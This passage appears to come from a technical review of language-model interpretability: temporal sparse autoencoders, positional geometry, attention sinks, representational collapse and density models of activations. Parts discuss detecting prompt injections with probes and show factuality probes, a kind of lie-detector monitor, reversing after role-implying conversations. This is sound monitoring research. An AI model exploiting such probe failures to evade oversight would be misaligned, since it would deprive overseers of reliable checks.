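Even a random w-dimensional subspace contains on average w/d of a vector's squared length. For 500 dimensions, this is 12% in Llama 3.1 8B, where d is 4,096, and 22% in Gemma 2 2B, where d is 2,304. The measured 80% is far above both.

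However, a random subspace is too weak a comparison, because activations don't spread evenly over all directions. Li and Subramani's counts for a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B (240 principal components for half the variance, 2,051 for 90%) imply that the first 500 hold at least 56%. A fixed subspace can thus capture more than half of the variance in their data, even though it is chosen without looking at the text in question. The subspace spanned by the 500 tokens of an unrelated article would capture less than the best 500 components, but probably much more than the 12% for a random subspace.

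Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline next to their result, but they don't explain in the caption or the method description how they constructed it. The most informative baseline would use 500 vectors from the same positions in other texts. Only the excess over that baseline would measure what a token shares specifically with its own context.

The figure also doesn't show that 80% of a vector is predictable, because the projection fits its coefficients for the 500 earlier vectors to the target itself. In Llama, where activations have 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 linearly independent vectors would reproduce the target perfectly, even if they were unrelated to it. The result is evidence of dependence between tokens, but not of non-stationarity, since a stationary sequence can also be strongly correlated. The evidence for non-stationarity comes from the effective dimension and the autocorrelation.

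### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about time

Summed over a text of T tokens, the loss of a standard SAE, with W as the dictionary and R as the sparsity penalty, is

Σₜ ‖xₜ − Wzₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)

Making this loss small is the same as making exp(−loss) large, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(−loss) = Πₜ exp(−‖xₜ − Wzₜ‖²) × Πₜ exp(−λR(zₜ))

In Bayesian terms, the first product is the likelihood of the activations given the features, with normally distributed errors. The second is the prior, the probability of the features before seeing any activations. The prior has a separate factor for each token, so features at different tokens are independent under it. These factors have the same form at every position, so the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 as at token 500.

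A TopK SAE makes the second assumption, that sparsity is constant, most strictly. Lubana and colleagues treat Batch TopK as assuming constant sparsity too, but a rising number of concepts would be much less of a problem for it, because its limit on active latents applies to a whole batch and later tokens can use a larger share of them.

An SAE with an independence prior can still activate a biology feature at every token of a text about biology, but it makes no use of the fact that the feature was active at recent tokens. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B to test whether this wastes information.

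Luo and colleagues first measured how long a feature's signal lasts. After a feature activated, the residual vectors of later tokens still pointed more in its direction than usual. This excess faded more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences taken from different documents, and the rate varied widely between features. They then added each feature's earlier activation, multiplied by a learned weight, to the SAE's reconstruction of a later token. This reduced the error on unseen text, but not when the earlier activations came from shuffled documents. Standard SAEs therefore leave usable information in the context, although less of it as the distance between the tokens grows.

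### Why nearby activations can get different features

Lubana and colleagues also prove that an SAE with too few active features must split smooth structure across different sets of features. Suppose the activations near a point x fill an m-dimensional sheet and the SAE can use only K features per token, with K smaller than m. If the SAE used the same K features for every nearby point, its reconstructions would all lie in a K-dimensional flat space and could not cover the sheet, so some points would have large errors. An SAE with low error must therefore switch to a different set of features somewhere near x. For example, if m = 2 and K = 1, the SAE must switch because a single feature can only produce points along a line, while the activations fill a two-dimensional patch.

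Two activations that differ only slightly may have different lists of features, which the paper calls support switching and connects to feature splitting. When this happens, the SAE's output no longer shows that the activations are close.

The main text states the result for K ≤ m, but the proof requires K < m, because two features can cover a flat two-dimensional patch without any switching. The proof also requires very accurate reconstruction. Within a patch of radius 0.1, replacing every point with the centre gives an error of at most 0.1, so an SAE whose usual errors are larger does not have to switch there. The SAEs that Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B left more than a quarter of the variance unexplained.

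It is also unclear whether K is smaller than m in practice. Neighbour-based estimates of local dimension in language models are often between 5 and 40, and SAEs commonly use 20 to 150 features per token. The rise in effective dimension doesn't settle this, because m is a local dimension and can stay small even when activations spread over many linear directions.

### Separating the predictable part

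Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues propose as an alternative, splits each activation into a part that depends on the context and a new part:

xₜ ≈ W(pₜ + nₜ)

To compute the predictable code pₜ, the method encodes the earlier activations as lists of non-negative feature strengths and takes a weighted average of them with a learned attention layer. The current activation serves as the query, so it helps determine how much weight each earlier token gets. An ordinary SAE then encodes what remains, xₜ − Wpₜ, as the sparse code nₜ. Because the penalty applies only to nₜ, the method assumes that the new information is independent over time, but doesn't assume this of the whole activation. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this weaker assumption may be false.

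The method was trained on activations for a billion tokens from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed activations on web text as well as a Batch TopK SAE did, with both explaining 79% of the variance. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length. The paper compares this with the 80% from the projection experiment, but the two figures measure different quantities. The predictable part alone explained only 17% of the variance, and the new part alone explained 66%. The predictable part is therefore long but varies little, and some of it may be the component that all activations share.

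Even so, the two codes contain different information. In 50 short stories that GPT-5 wrote with abrupt changes of event, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. This difference was small in standard SAE codes and in the new code. In conversations, the predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. When the model read a random walk over a 3 × 3 grid of words, the predictable code showed the grid's layout most clearly. Replacing the predictable code with that of another square changed the predicted next word as expected for four of the nine squares, while standard SAE codes allowed almost no such control.

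Some of these results follow from the design, because an average over earlier tokens changes slowly no matter what is averaged. With equal weights on the last 50 tokens, for example, each step replaces only one fiftieth of the total. A running average of the raw activations would therefore be a useful control for the experiments on stories and conversations.

The results on sentences such as "The old man the boat" also call for caution. Lubana and colleagues report that predictable codes group "man" with "the boat", as the correct reading requires, whereas SAE codes follow the misleading reading. But the code for "man" is complete before "the boat" appears, so any such grouping must come from the codes of the later words, which are by construction mixtures of earlier activations.

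The method's attention layer is large, with about 1.07 billion parameters for 16,384 features, according to Luo and colleagues. The predictable code isn't sparse. It uses roughly 2,000 dictionary entries, so nobody can read it as a short list of concepts. These entries vary together in only 20 to 30 effective dimensions. In Llama models, training could fail when the sparse part suddenly took over the reconstruction, until Lubana and colleagues changed how that part selects features. At layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable part never dominated, perhaps because late layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need.

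### Rewarding features that change slowly

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the usual encoder and change the loss. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level features, such as the topic of a passage, and the rest for local ones, such as parts of speech. The high-level features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the local features reconstruct what remains.

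An additional term encourages the high-level features to stay similar from one token to the next. For a batch of N pairs of neighbouring tokens, let zᵢ be the high-level code of the second token in pair i and zᵢ′ that of the first. With s as cosine similarity, the term for pair i is

−ln( exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) )

The first term is small when a token's code resembles its neighbour's code more than the codes of tokens from other pairs. The comparison with other pairs matters because a code that never changed would also be perfectly smooth. A second term makes the same comparison in the other direction.

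In Gemma 2 2B, the resulting SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a Batch TopK SAE. Probes on its features were better at identifying an exam question's subject and the question a token came from, and almost as good at identifying parts of speech. In a steering test with 30 features, the high-level features changed the subject of the output with less loss of coherence than standard SAE features did. Another language model graded these outputs, with manual checks.

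When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a simple penalty on changes between neighbours, probes in Pythia 160M scored 0.07 lower on subjects and 0.10 lower on contexts. Comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised the context probe's score by 0.11 but lowered the part-of-speech probe's score by 0.10, so what counts as context depends on which token is used for comparison.

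The main drawback is that the analyst has to decide in advance how many features should be slow. The separation may also depend on details of training. Bhalla and colleagues measured roughness as the largest jump in a feature's strength between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. In Pythia, they found 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for the others. Luo and colleagues trained their own version on the same model and reported the opposite order, 0.18 and 0.11. The two groups agree on Gemma, with 0.10 and 0.15.

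### Learning a timescale for each feature

Persistent SAEs avoid the fixed division. Each feature j has a state sⱼ that retains part of its previous value and adds part of the feature's new activation aⱼ:

sⱼ(t) = rⱼ sⱼ(t−1) + (1 − rⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. Training sets the coefficient rⱼ along with the other parameters, and a high value is useful only if the feature's past activations help reconstruct later tokens. Without new activations, a state with r = 0.9 halves in about seven tokens. At the maximum r of 0.999, halving takes 693 tokens, longer than the 256-token sequences used for training.

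Most features were fast, and a small fraction were slow. The table gives the results of Luo and colleagues for Gemma 2 2B. Lower roughness means smoother features. The explanation score measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when it activates. For Persistent SAEs, slow features are the 1% with the highest coefficients and fast features are the 50% with the lowest. Matryoshka SAEs are standard SAEs with a smaller dictionary nested inside the full one.

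| SAE | Variance explained | Roughness, slow / fast | Explanation score, slow / fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 73% | 0.14 overall | 0.87 overall |
| Matryoshka | 72% | 0.15 overall | 0.89 overall |
| Temporal | 70% | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Persistent | 73% | 0.03 / 0.18 | 0.79 / 0.89 |

The slow features are therefore the hardest to describe from single activations, but as a group they contain information about a text's subject. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the current subject. The probes did nearly as well when features were selected slowest first as when they were selected using the subject labels. Slow features activated unusually often at punctuation and conjunctions, where models may gather information about the preceding text.

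Luo and colleagues also tried to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. They ran transcripts of such agents through Gemma 2 2B and trained probes to detect an injection from the features at the end of the suspicious text. When tested up to 350 tokens later, probes on slow features still worked to some extent, while probes on standard SAE features fell towards chance.

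This does not show that Gemma itself retained the signal, because the state carries old activations forward even if the residual stream has lost them. Luo and colleagues note that the signal could come either from this memory or from new activations of the same features. A monitor could also keep a record of an injection by storing an ordinary probe's highest score so far. Steering provides better evidence about the model. When Gemma was asked whether an injection had occurred, adding directions from the slow features changed its answer more than adding directions from other features did.

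Persistence also makes the description less sparse. Each token activates about 20 features, but 400 to 500 have a non-zero state, and the decoder uses them all. When Luo and colleagues limited the decoder to 20 states, reconstruction remained within the range of standard SAEs. Each coefficient is the same for every text, so a slow feature can persist after the subject has changed.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

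All three methods assume that a dictionary direction keeps its meaning throughout a text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar assumption for linear probes, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

They wrote yes/no questions with known answers and gave the model each question with both "Yes" and "No" as the reply. A logistic regression then learned to tell factual from non-factual replies, using the residual vector at the answer token. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is the sum over questions of

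φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)

A positive margin means that the probe tends to rank correct answers higher, and a negative one that it tends to rank them lower.

A factuality probe trained without any preceding conversation failed after the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few inverted answers. Its margin became negative, as did that of a similar probe for ethics. Such probes may have learned to detect the expected answer, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the factuality probe had to work whether or not the model was supposed to invert its answers.

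They then inserted two scripted conversations before the questions. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. This reversal happened in almost all layers from which the probe could read factuality, beginning about a third of the way through the model.

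The model's own answers also changed. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the correct answers about a model's consciousness are disputed. The effect also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day, but it answered the harder questions too poorly for the main test. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks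 for directions with consistent scores for opposite answers, often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general questions.

The preceding conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that made "Yes" more likely when there was no preceding conversation. Adding the same direction made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation. This direction comes from a different token than the factuality probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the probe's direction.

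### A moving concept or a change of role?

A reversed margin could mean that factuality has moved to another direction, or that the direction has not changed and the model now represents particular statements on its opposite side. The results on the general questions favour the second explanation, because the probe still ranked their answers correctly in the same conversation. If factuality had moved to another direction, the probe should have failed on those questions too.

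Lampinen and colleagues think that the model adopts a role and that its representations follow what the character would say. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung with each change of speaker. A lasting change in what the model has stored about the world probably wouldn't produce such quick swings. Stories changed the margin much less, even one about a language model that becomes conscious, perhaps because the text made clear that they were fiction. When the chakras conversation continued with the model criticising its earlier replies, the margin moved back towards the correct answers but remained negative.

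If the role explanation is right, the direction may represent what the current speaker would say is true, which matches the truth in most short prompts. The opposite-day examples train the probe to ignore an explicit instruction to invert answers, but not a role that the conversation implies. Another direction could still represent the truth. Researchers could look for it by training a new probe on topic questions asked within conversations that imply a role, then testing it on conversations about other topics.

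In either case, high accuracy on short prompts is a poor guide to a probe's accuracy in long conversations. The probe has to be tested during the conversation, with questions about the topic under discussion whose correct answers are known independently of the model. General questions aren't enough, because Gemma's probe would have passed that test while ranking the answers about chakras the wrong way round. Suitable questions are hardest to find for a lie detector, because people would want to use one when they don't know the answer.

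## What do position and sequence length do to activations?

Residual vectors depend on a token's position and on how many earlier tokens its attention heads can average over, whatever those tokens mean. A probe may therefore fail late in a conversation because of the text's length as well as its content.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate the influence of position from that of the text by taking averages. They record one layer for C texts, each T tokens long. If h(c, t) is the vector at position t of text c, they write

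h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + rem(c, t)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The position mean pos(t) is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context mean ctx(c) is the average over all positions of text c, also minus μ. The remainder rem(c, t) is what is left of the vector after subtracting these three terms. Statisticians use the same calculation, two-way analysis of variance, to separate the effects of two factors.

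Take a single coordinate, two texts and three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Text B | 3 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Position average | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The position means are −3, −1 and 4, and the context means are −1 and 1. The last value of text B is 11, the sum of the overall mean (5), its position mean (4), its context mean (1) and a remainder of 1. The squared deviations from 5 add up to 62. Position accounts for 52 of this, context for 6 and the remainder for 4. These parts sum exactly to the total because both texts have a value at every position.

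In real activations, the remainder contains most of what is specific to the token itself, because different texts have different words at position t and averaging across texts largely cancels out their effects.

### The curve of position means

Song and Zhong found that a layer's position means lie close to a smooth curve that spans only about ten dimensions. The table gives averages over the layers of four models, measured on web text. Relative size compares the position means with the whole vectors after subtracting μ, with each measured along the direction in which it is largest.

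| Model | Dimensions of the position means | Relative size | Cosine with context means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The difference in size between GPT-2 and Llama 2 is probably due to how the models encode position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so position enters the residual stream directly. Llama models use rotary encodings, which rotate each attention head's queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, without adding anything directly to the stream.

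Context means cluster by document. In GPT-2, the average cosine between two context means was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. Song and Zhong also conclude that position means and context means are nearly at right angles, and that the model therefore keeps the two kinds of information apart. The angles are weak evidence for this in GPT-2, because random directions in its 768 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, with cosines of typical size 0.04. In Llama 2, the cosines between position and context means are well above chance, so the separation is less clean.

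Smoothness helps explain the small number of dimensions. If the cosine between pos(s) and pos(t) changes gradually with s and t, a few slow cosine waves can reproduce the table of cosines. Song and Zhong prove that with k waves the error is at most 6/(8k)^m times a measure of roughness, where m is the order of smoothness. For m = 2, doubling the number of waves divides this limit by four. The curve doesn't depend on the text making sense, since the lowest frequencies accounted for 99.5% of the pattern in GPT-2 even on computer code, and for 95.6% in BLOOM on random tokens.

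A smooth position curve can also make attention local. If the positional part of a head's attention score is highest at the current token and changes slowly, it must also be high at neighbouring tokens. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part peaked at the current token for over 80% of positions.

### A helix in GPT-2 and a tail in LLaMA

Adam Scherlis in 2022 and Adam Yedidia in 2023 described GPT-2's learned position vectors as a helix. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* later studied this shape in the residual stream of GPT-2 Large. It took the vectors from 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens each, scaled them to length 1, averaged them over passages and middle layers, and plotted the first six principal components in pairs. All 15 plots showed a regular pattern.

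LLaMA-7B showed a different pattern on passages of 2,048 tokens. The earliest positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later positions, but this was visible only in the first few components. The paper does not establish the cause, which could be the rotary encodings or attention outputs becoming more alike as they average over more tokens.

A simple calculation shows that averaging alone can produce a tail. Suppose a head attends equally to all available tokens, the first token always contributes the vector s, and the others contribute m on average. The mean output at position t is then

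(s + (t − 1)m)/t = m + (s − m)/t

This point has covered half the distance from s to m by position 2, 90% by position 10 and 99.9% by position 1,000. The early positions are spread out and the later ones are close together, even though the only positional signal the head receives is the number of tokens it can attend to. Both causes may still contribute to a real tail.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* identified five attention heads in the second and third layers of GPT-2 that pass on the absolute position of the token they attend to. One usually attends to the previous token, one attends widely, and three attend to the marker at the start of the text. When the same word occurs in different places, 90% to 99% of the variation in these heads' outputs lies in GPT-2's positional subspace. The paper also describes the heads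 as rewriting position into a new subspace, which may overlap with the original one. Ablating the new subspace raised the loss by 0.0117 nats, 38 times as much as the controls did, but this is only a 1.2% increase in perplexity, so the model depends only slightly on this copy of position.

### How averaging makes long texts look alike

A longer text gives each attention head more vectors to average, and one extra token then changes the average less. If the vectors are single numbers and attention is equal, the average of n ones and one zero is n/(n + 1). With one more one, it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The difference is

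(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

Many models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values just below 1 are 1/256 apart. The average of n ones and a single zero is n/(n + 1), and adding another 1 raises it by 1/240 for n = 14 and 1/272 for n = 15. From n = 15 onwards, the increase is smaller than the bfloat16 spacing, but the two averages can still round to different values. They first round to the same value at n = 18, when 18/19 and 19/20 both become 243/256. With more than 511 ones, the average rounds to exactly 1, which is what it would be without the zero.

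Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove a version of this for a whole transformer and call it representational collapse. They compare a text with the same text after its last token has appeared once more. As the text grows, the final vectors of the two last tokens become arbitrarily close. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The token vectors and attention scores are bounded, so the weight on any single token shrinks towards zero as the text grows.
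- The effect of position on the scores fades to zero with distance.
- The two texts end in the same token.

The second assumption is needed because an extra token moves all the others one place further away. If this shifted a head's scores from 1, 0, 1, 0, … to 0, 1, 0, 1, …, its attention weights would change by a total of 0.92, however long the text was.

The third condition, that both texts end in the same token, is needed because of the residual connection. Each block adds its output to the token's own vector, so two different last tokens start apart and need not converge. If one text ends in 0 and the other in 1, adding the average to the last token leaves a difference of about 1 at any length. If both end in 1, only the tiny difference between the averages remains. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes collapse as affecting texts that differ only in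 their last token, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Uneven attention delays the collapse. If one token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, it receives 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 18% among 100,000. The theorem applies to a fixed model as length goes to infinity, so a head that attends mostly to the right token can still work well at ordinary lengths.

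Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a sequence of ones. The largest difference between the final vectors for n and n + 1 ones had shrunk nearly to the limit of numerical precision by about 50 digits. With random digits, the difference also shrank with length, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct, as expected if repetition causes the problem.

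Counting is also difficult because attention weights always sum to one. Without a causal mask or positional information, a transformer gives a 1 the same vector in "10" as in "1100", and likewise a 0, because the two strings have equal proportions of ones and zeros. The mask and positional encodings make the vectors differ, but they don't provide a count.

### Over-squashing

Representational collapse compares the vectors of two texts. Over-squashing concerns a single text and describes how little the last token's final vector may depend on a particular earlier token. Barbero and colleagues measure it by the derivative of that final vector with respect to the token's embedding. Information can travel from token i to the last token along many paths, staying in place or moving to a later token in each layer. The derivative is at most a constant times

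the sum, over all paths, of the product of the weights along the path

Each weight is the attention from one token to the other, divided by a normalisation factor. The residual connection adds 1 to it when the path stays at the same token. The formula is simplified by assuming that attention weights don't depend on the text and that normalisation divides by a constant.

Consider five tokens, three layers, equal attention and a normalisation factor of 1:

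| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths to the last token's final vector | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the total weight | 33% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 22% |

The first token has the most paths and the largest share. The last token has only one path, but the residual connection keeps that path strong, so the fourth token has the smallest share. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 100%. Barbero and colleagues prove this limit for attention that is the same in every layer and, except at the first position, never goes entirely to one token.

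They relate the formula to the observation that language models often retrieve information best from the start or end of a text. They attribute the advantage at the end to a learned preference for recent tokens. The example suggests that the residual connection also contributes, at least for the last token. The formula allows early tokens to have more influence than late ones, but it gives only an upper limit, so whether they do depends on where the heads attend.

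In the accompanying experiments, Gemini 1.5 had to give the last digit of a long row of ones followed by a zero. It began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, when ones and zeros alternated, or when the prompt warned that the answer might not be a one. The residual connection would have preserved the zero's identity in its own vector, but a chat model answers from a later token, which has to retrieve the zero through attention. The improvement after a warning suggests that the model could sometimes still do this, so the failure may not mean that the information was lost.

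### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

Repeated averaging also makes the vectors of tokens within a text more alike. In a simplified model without feed-forward blocks or normalisation, suppose the first of two tokens, with vector x₁, attends only to itself, and the second, with vector x₂, attends equally to both. If each layer replaced a vector with the attention output, their difference would halve per layer, leaving 0.1% after ten layers. With a residual connection, the first vector becomes 2x₁ and the second becomes 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₁. Relative to the vectors' growing length, the difference then shrinks by a quarter per layer, leaving 5.6% after ten.

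If an attention sink with a value vector of zero precedes the two tokens and receives 90% of the attention from each, one layer changes the first vector to 1.1x₁ and the second to 1.05x₂ + 0.05x₁. After ten layers, 63% of the relative difference between the vectors remains.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn sinks for this purpose. Mixing increases with text length and the number of layers, so sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. To test length, they trained models with about 120 million parameters on five billion tokens each, changing only how many tokens the model received at once. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and became much more common as the training texts got longer. The models reached similar losses.

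This is good evidence that training length affects sinks, since the models otherwise had the same design and amount of data, but it doesn't establish that mixing is the reason. A longer context also contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to ignore, which would make a sink useful even in a single-layer model. The mixing explanation also fits poorly with one of the training experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, where sinks became rarer when the loss covered only late positions, even though those have the longest contexts.

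The evidence on model size is weaker. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention rises from 46% in the 8B model to 73% in the 70B and 78% in the 405B. These models differ in width and number of heads as well as depth, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

Barbero and colleagues tested the effect on mixing more directly in Gemma 7B. They changed one word in a text, for example replacing "greatest" with "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the marker at the start of the text, which normally serves as the sink. One head in the first layer shows how a sink can limit mixing. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and the apostrophe has a large value vector. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker, which has a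 small value vector.

Removing the marker also gives Gemma an input unlike those it saw in training, and this alone could disturb its vectors. In a 120-million-parameter model trained with a marker always in first position, removing the marker eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and its loss was about 2.70 with or without a marker. The first model therefore failed because it relied on a particular token, not because models generally need a marker.

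The gated models described earlier formed few attention sinks. A gate can also limit mixing between tokens, so these models fit the idea that sinks are one way to limit mixing better than the idea that sinks themselves are necessary.

### Making texts of unequal length comparable

Since position and length affect the vectors, an analyst has to decide which tokens to compare when texts differ in length. The choice determines how much weight each text gets and which positions appear in the data. The table shows the effect of each choice on a set of 100 texts of 12 tokens and 100 texts of 500 tokens.

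| Choice | Vectors | Share from short texts | Positions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of each text | 200 | 50% | 12 and 500 |
| All tokens pooled | 51,200 | 2.3% | 1 to 500 |
| Position 10 only | 200 | 50% | 10 |
| Position 100 only | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Average over each text | 200 | 50% | 1 to 12, or 1 to 500 |
| First 12 tokens of each text | 2,400 | 50% | 1 to 12 |
| All tokens except the first | 51,000 | 2.2% | 2 to 500 |

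A sample of only last-token activations estimates the distribution of the vectors from which the model predicts what follows a text. It suits questions about that prediction, which is why Barbero and colleagues chose it. Every text counts equally, but the position of its last token depends on its length. If the questions in a dataset are short and the articles are long, a probe could tell them apart from position alone. Baroni and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using passages of 100 words each. The last token of a complete text is also often a full stop, so the sample can contain few ordinary words.

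Pooling all tokens estimates what a randomly chosen token looks like, so long texts dominate. This suits questions about average occurrences. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, for example, averages all the vectors of a given word across a large collection of web text. To estimate a typical text instead, an analyst can weight each token by 1/T, where T is the length of its text. Neither method removes differences in position. First tokens make up 8.3% of the vectors from the short texts but 0.2% of those from the long texts, so two pooled groups can differ just because one has a larger share of massive activations.

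Analyzing one position at a time estimates how vectors vary between texts at that position. Song and Zhong use this method to obtain their position means, and Lubana and colleagues use it to show that the effective dimension rises along a text. If the texts differ in length, later positions include only the longer ones, so a change between positions 10 and 100 could reflect the missing short texts instead of an effect of position. Using the same texts at every position, as Song and Zhong do, avoids this problem.

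Averaging activations over a text's tokens estimates its general content and partly cancels variation between individual tokens. This works well when all texts have the same length, as for Song and Zhong's context means. Otherwise, the averages also differ because of position. If text A in the first table ended after its second token, its average would fall from 4 to 2.5. The gap between the two texts' averages would grow from 2 to 3.5, although their averages over the first two positions differ by only 1.

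Massive activations make this worse. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's massive activation averages 2,557, which adds 213 to the mean over a 12-token text but only 5 to the mean over a 500-token text. The leading principal component of such means could therefore largely reflect text length. Means over short texts are also noisier, although the noise shrinks more slowly than 1/√T, where T is the number of tokens, because neighbouring tokens are correlated.

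Truncation makes texts equal in length by keeping only their first tokens. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* cut its book passages to the longest input each model accepted. Because of the causal mask, removing the end of a text leaves the remaining vectors unchanged, whereas removing the beginning would change all of them. Truncated samples only show how texts begin, so a cut at 12 tokens reveals nothing about long contexts. With a higher limit, the analyst must either discard short texts, which favours long documents, or pad them and exclude the padding vectors from the analysis.

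Leaving out the first token gives an estimate of the distribution of ordinary tokens. The same paper did this for most of its plots because the first token's large norm would have hidden everything else. For the position curves, it scaled all vectors to length 1 instead, so it could keep the first token. Leaving out the first token matters most for short texts, where it is a larger share of the data. It doesn't correct the unequal weight of long texts or, in models such as LLaMA2-7B, remove the massive activations at full stops and newlines. It is safer to run the model on the complete text and drop the first vector afterwards, because deleting the token from the input can remove the sink and change every other vector, as it did in the model whose loss rose to 7.56.

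## Can the whole distribution of activations be modelled?

The choice of tokens determines which distribution a sample of activations represents. A density model estimates that distribution as a function p(x), which is larger where activations are more common. An SAE dictionary doesn't specify which sums of its vectors occur as activations.

One reason to model p(x) is to distinguish natural activations, which the transformer computes from some text, from artificial ones created by an intervention. Steering often adds a vector whose norm is as large as the activation's, and the result may be unlike anything later blocks received in training. A density model could detect such an activation or replace it with a similar but more natural one.

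But high density doesn't guarantee that a vector is typical. If 4,096 coordinates are independent and standard normal, the density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all samples have a length between 62 and 66. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this effect to explain why generative models can give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), some researchers instead attribute this to errors in the fitted models. In either case, a detector should check whether a vector's density is typical of real samples, not just high.

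### A mixture of local regions

The simplest density model is a single Gaussian, but it fits curved data badly. For activations on a circle, such as the weekdays, its density would be highest at the centre, where there are no activations. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use many Gaussians, each covering a small region. Their model is a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a method from the 1990s:

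p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K N(x; μ_K, C_K), where C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

N(x; μ, C) is the density of a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance C. The weights π_k sum to one, μ_k is the centre of region k, and W_k is a d × R matrix whose columns span the directions in which activations vary within that region. The diagonal matrix Ψ, which all regions share, accounts for independent noise in each coordinate. Shafran and colleagues chose R = 10, so with d = 4,096, W_k has 40,960 entries, compared with more than eight million distinct entries in a full covariance matrix.

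Bayes' rule gives the probability that an activation belongs to region k, which is called the region's responsibility:

r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

If one region has nearly all the responsibility, the activation splits into that region's centre and a local offset:

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z, where z = (I + W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and a region is centred at (10, 0), with the single column W = (0, 3) and noise of variance 1. The activation (10.5, 5) gives z = 3 × 5/(1 + 9) = 1.5, so its offset is (0, 4.5) and its reconstruction is (10, 4.5). The remaining (0.5, 0.5) is noise under the model. Rotating the columns of W_k among themselves leaves C_k unchanged, so the data determine the subspace they span but not the individual columns.

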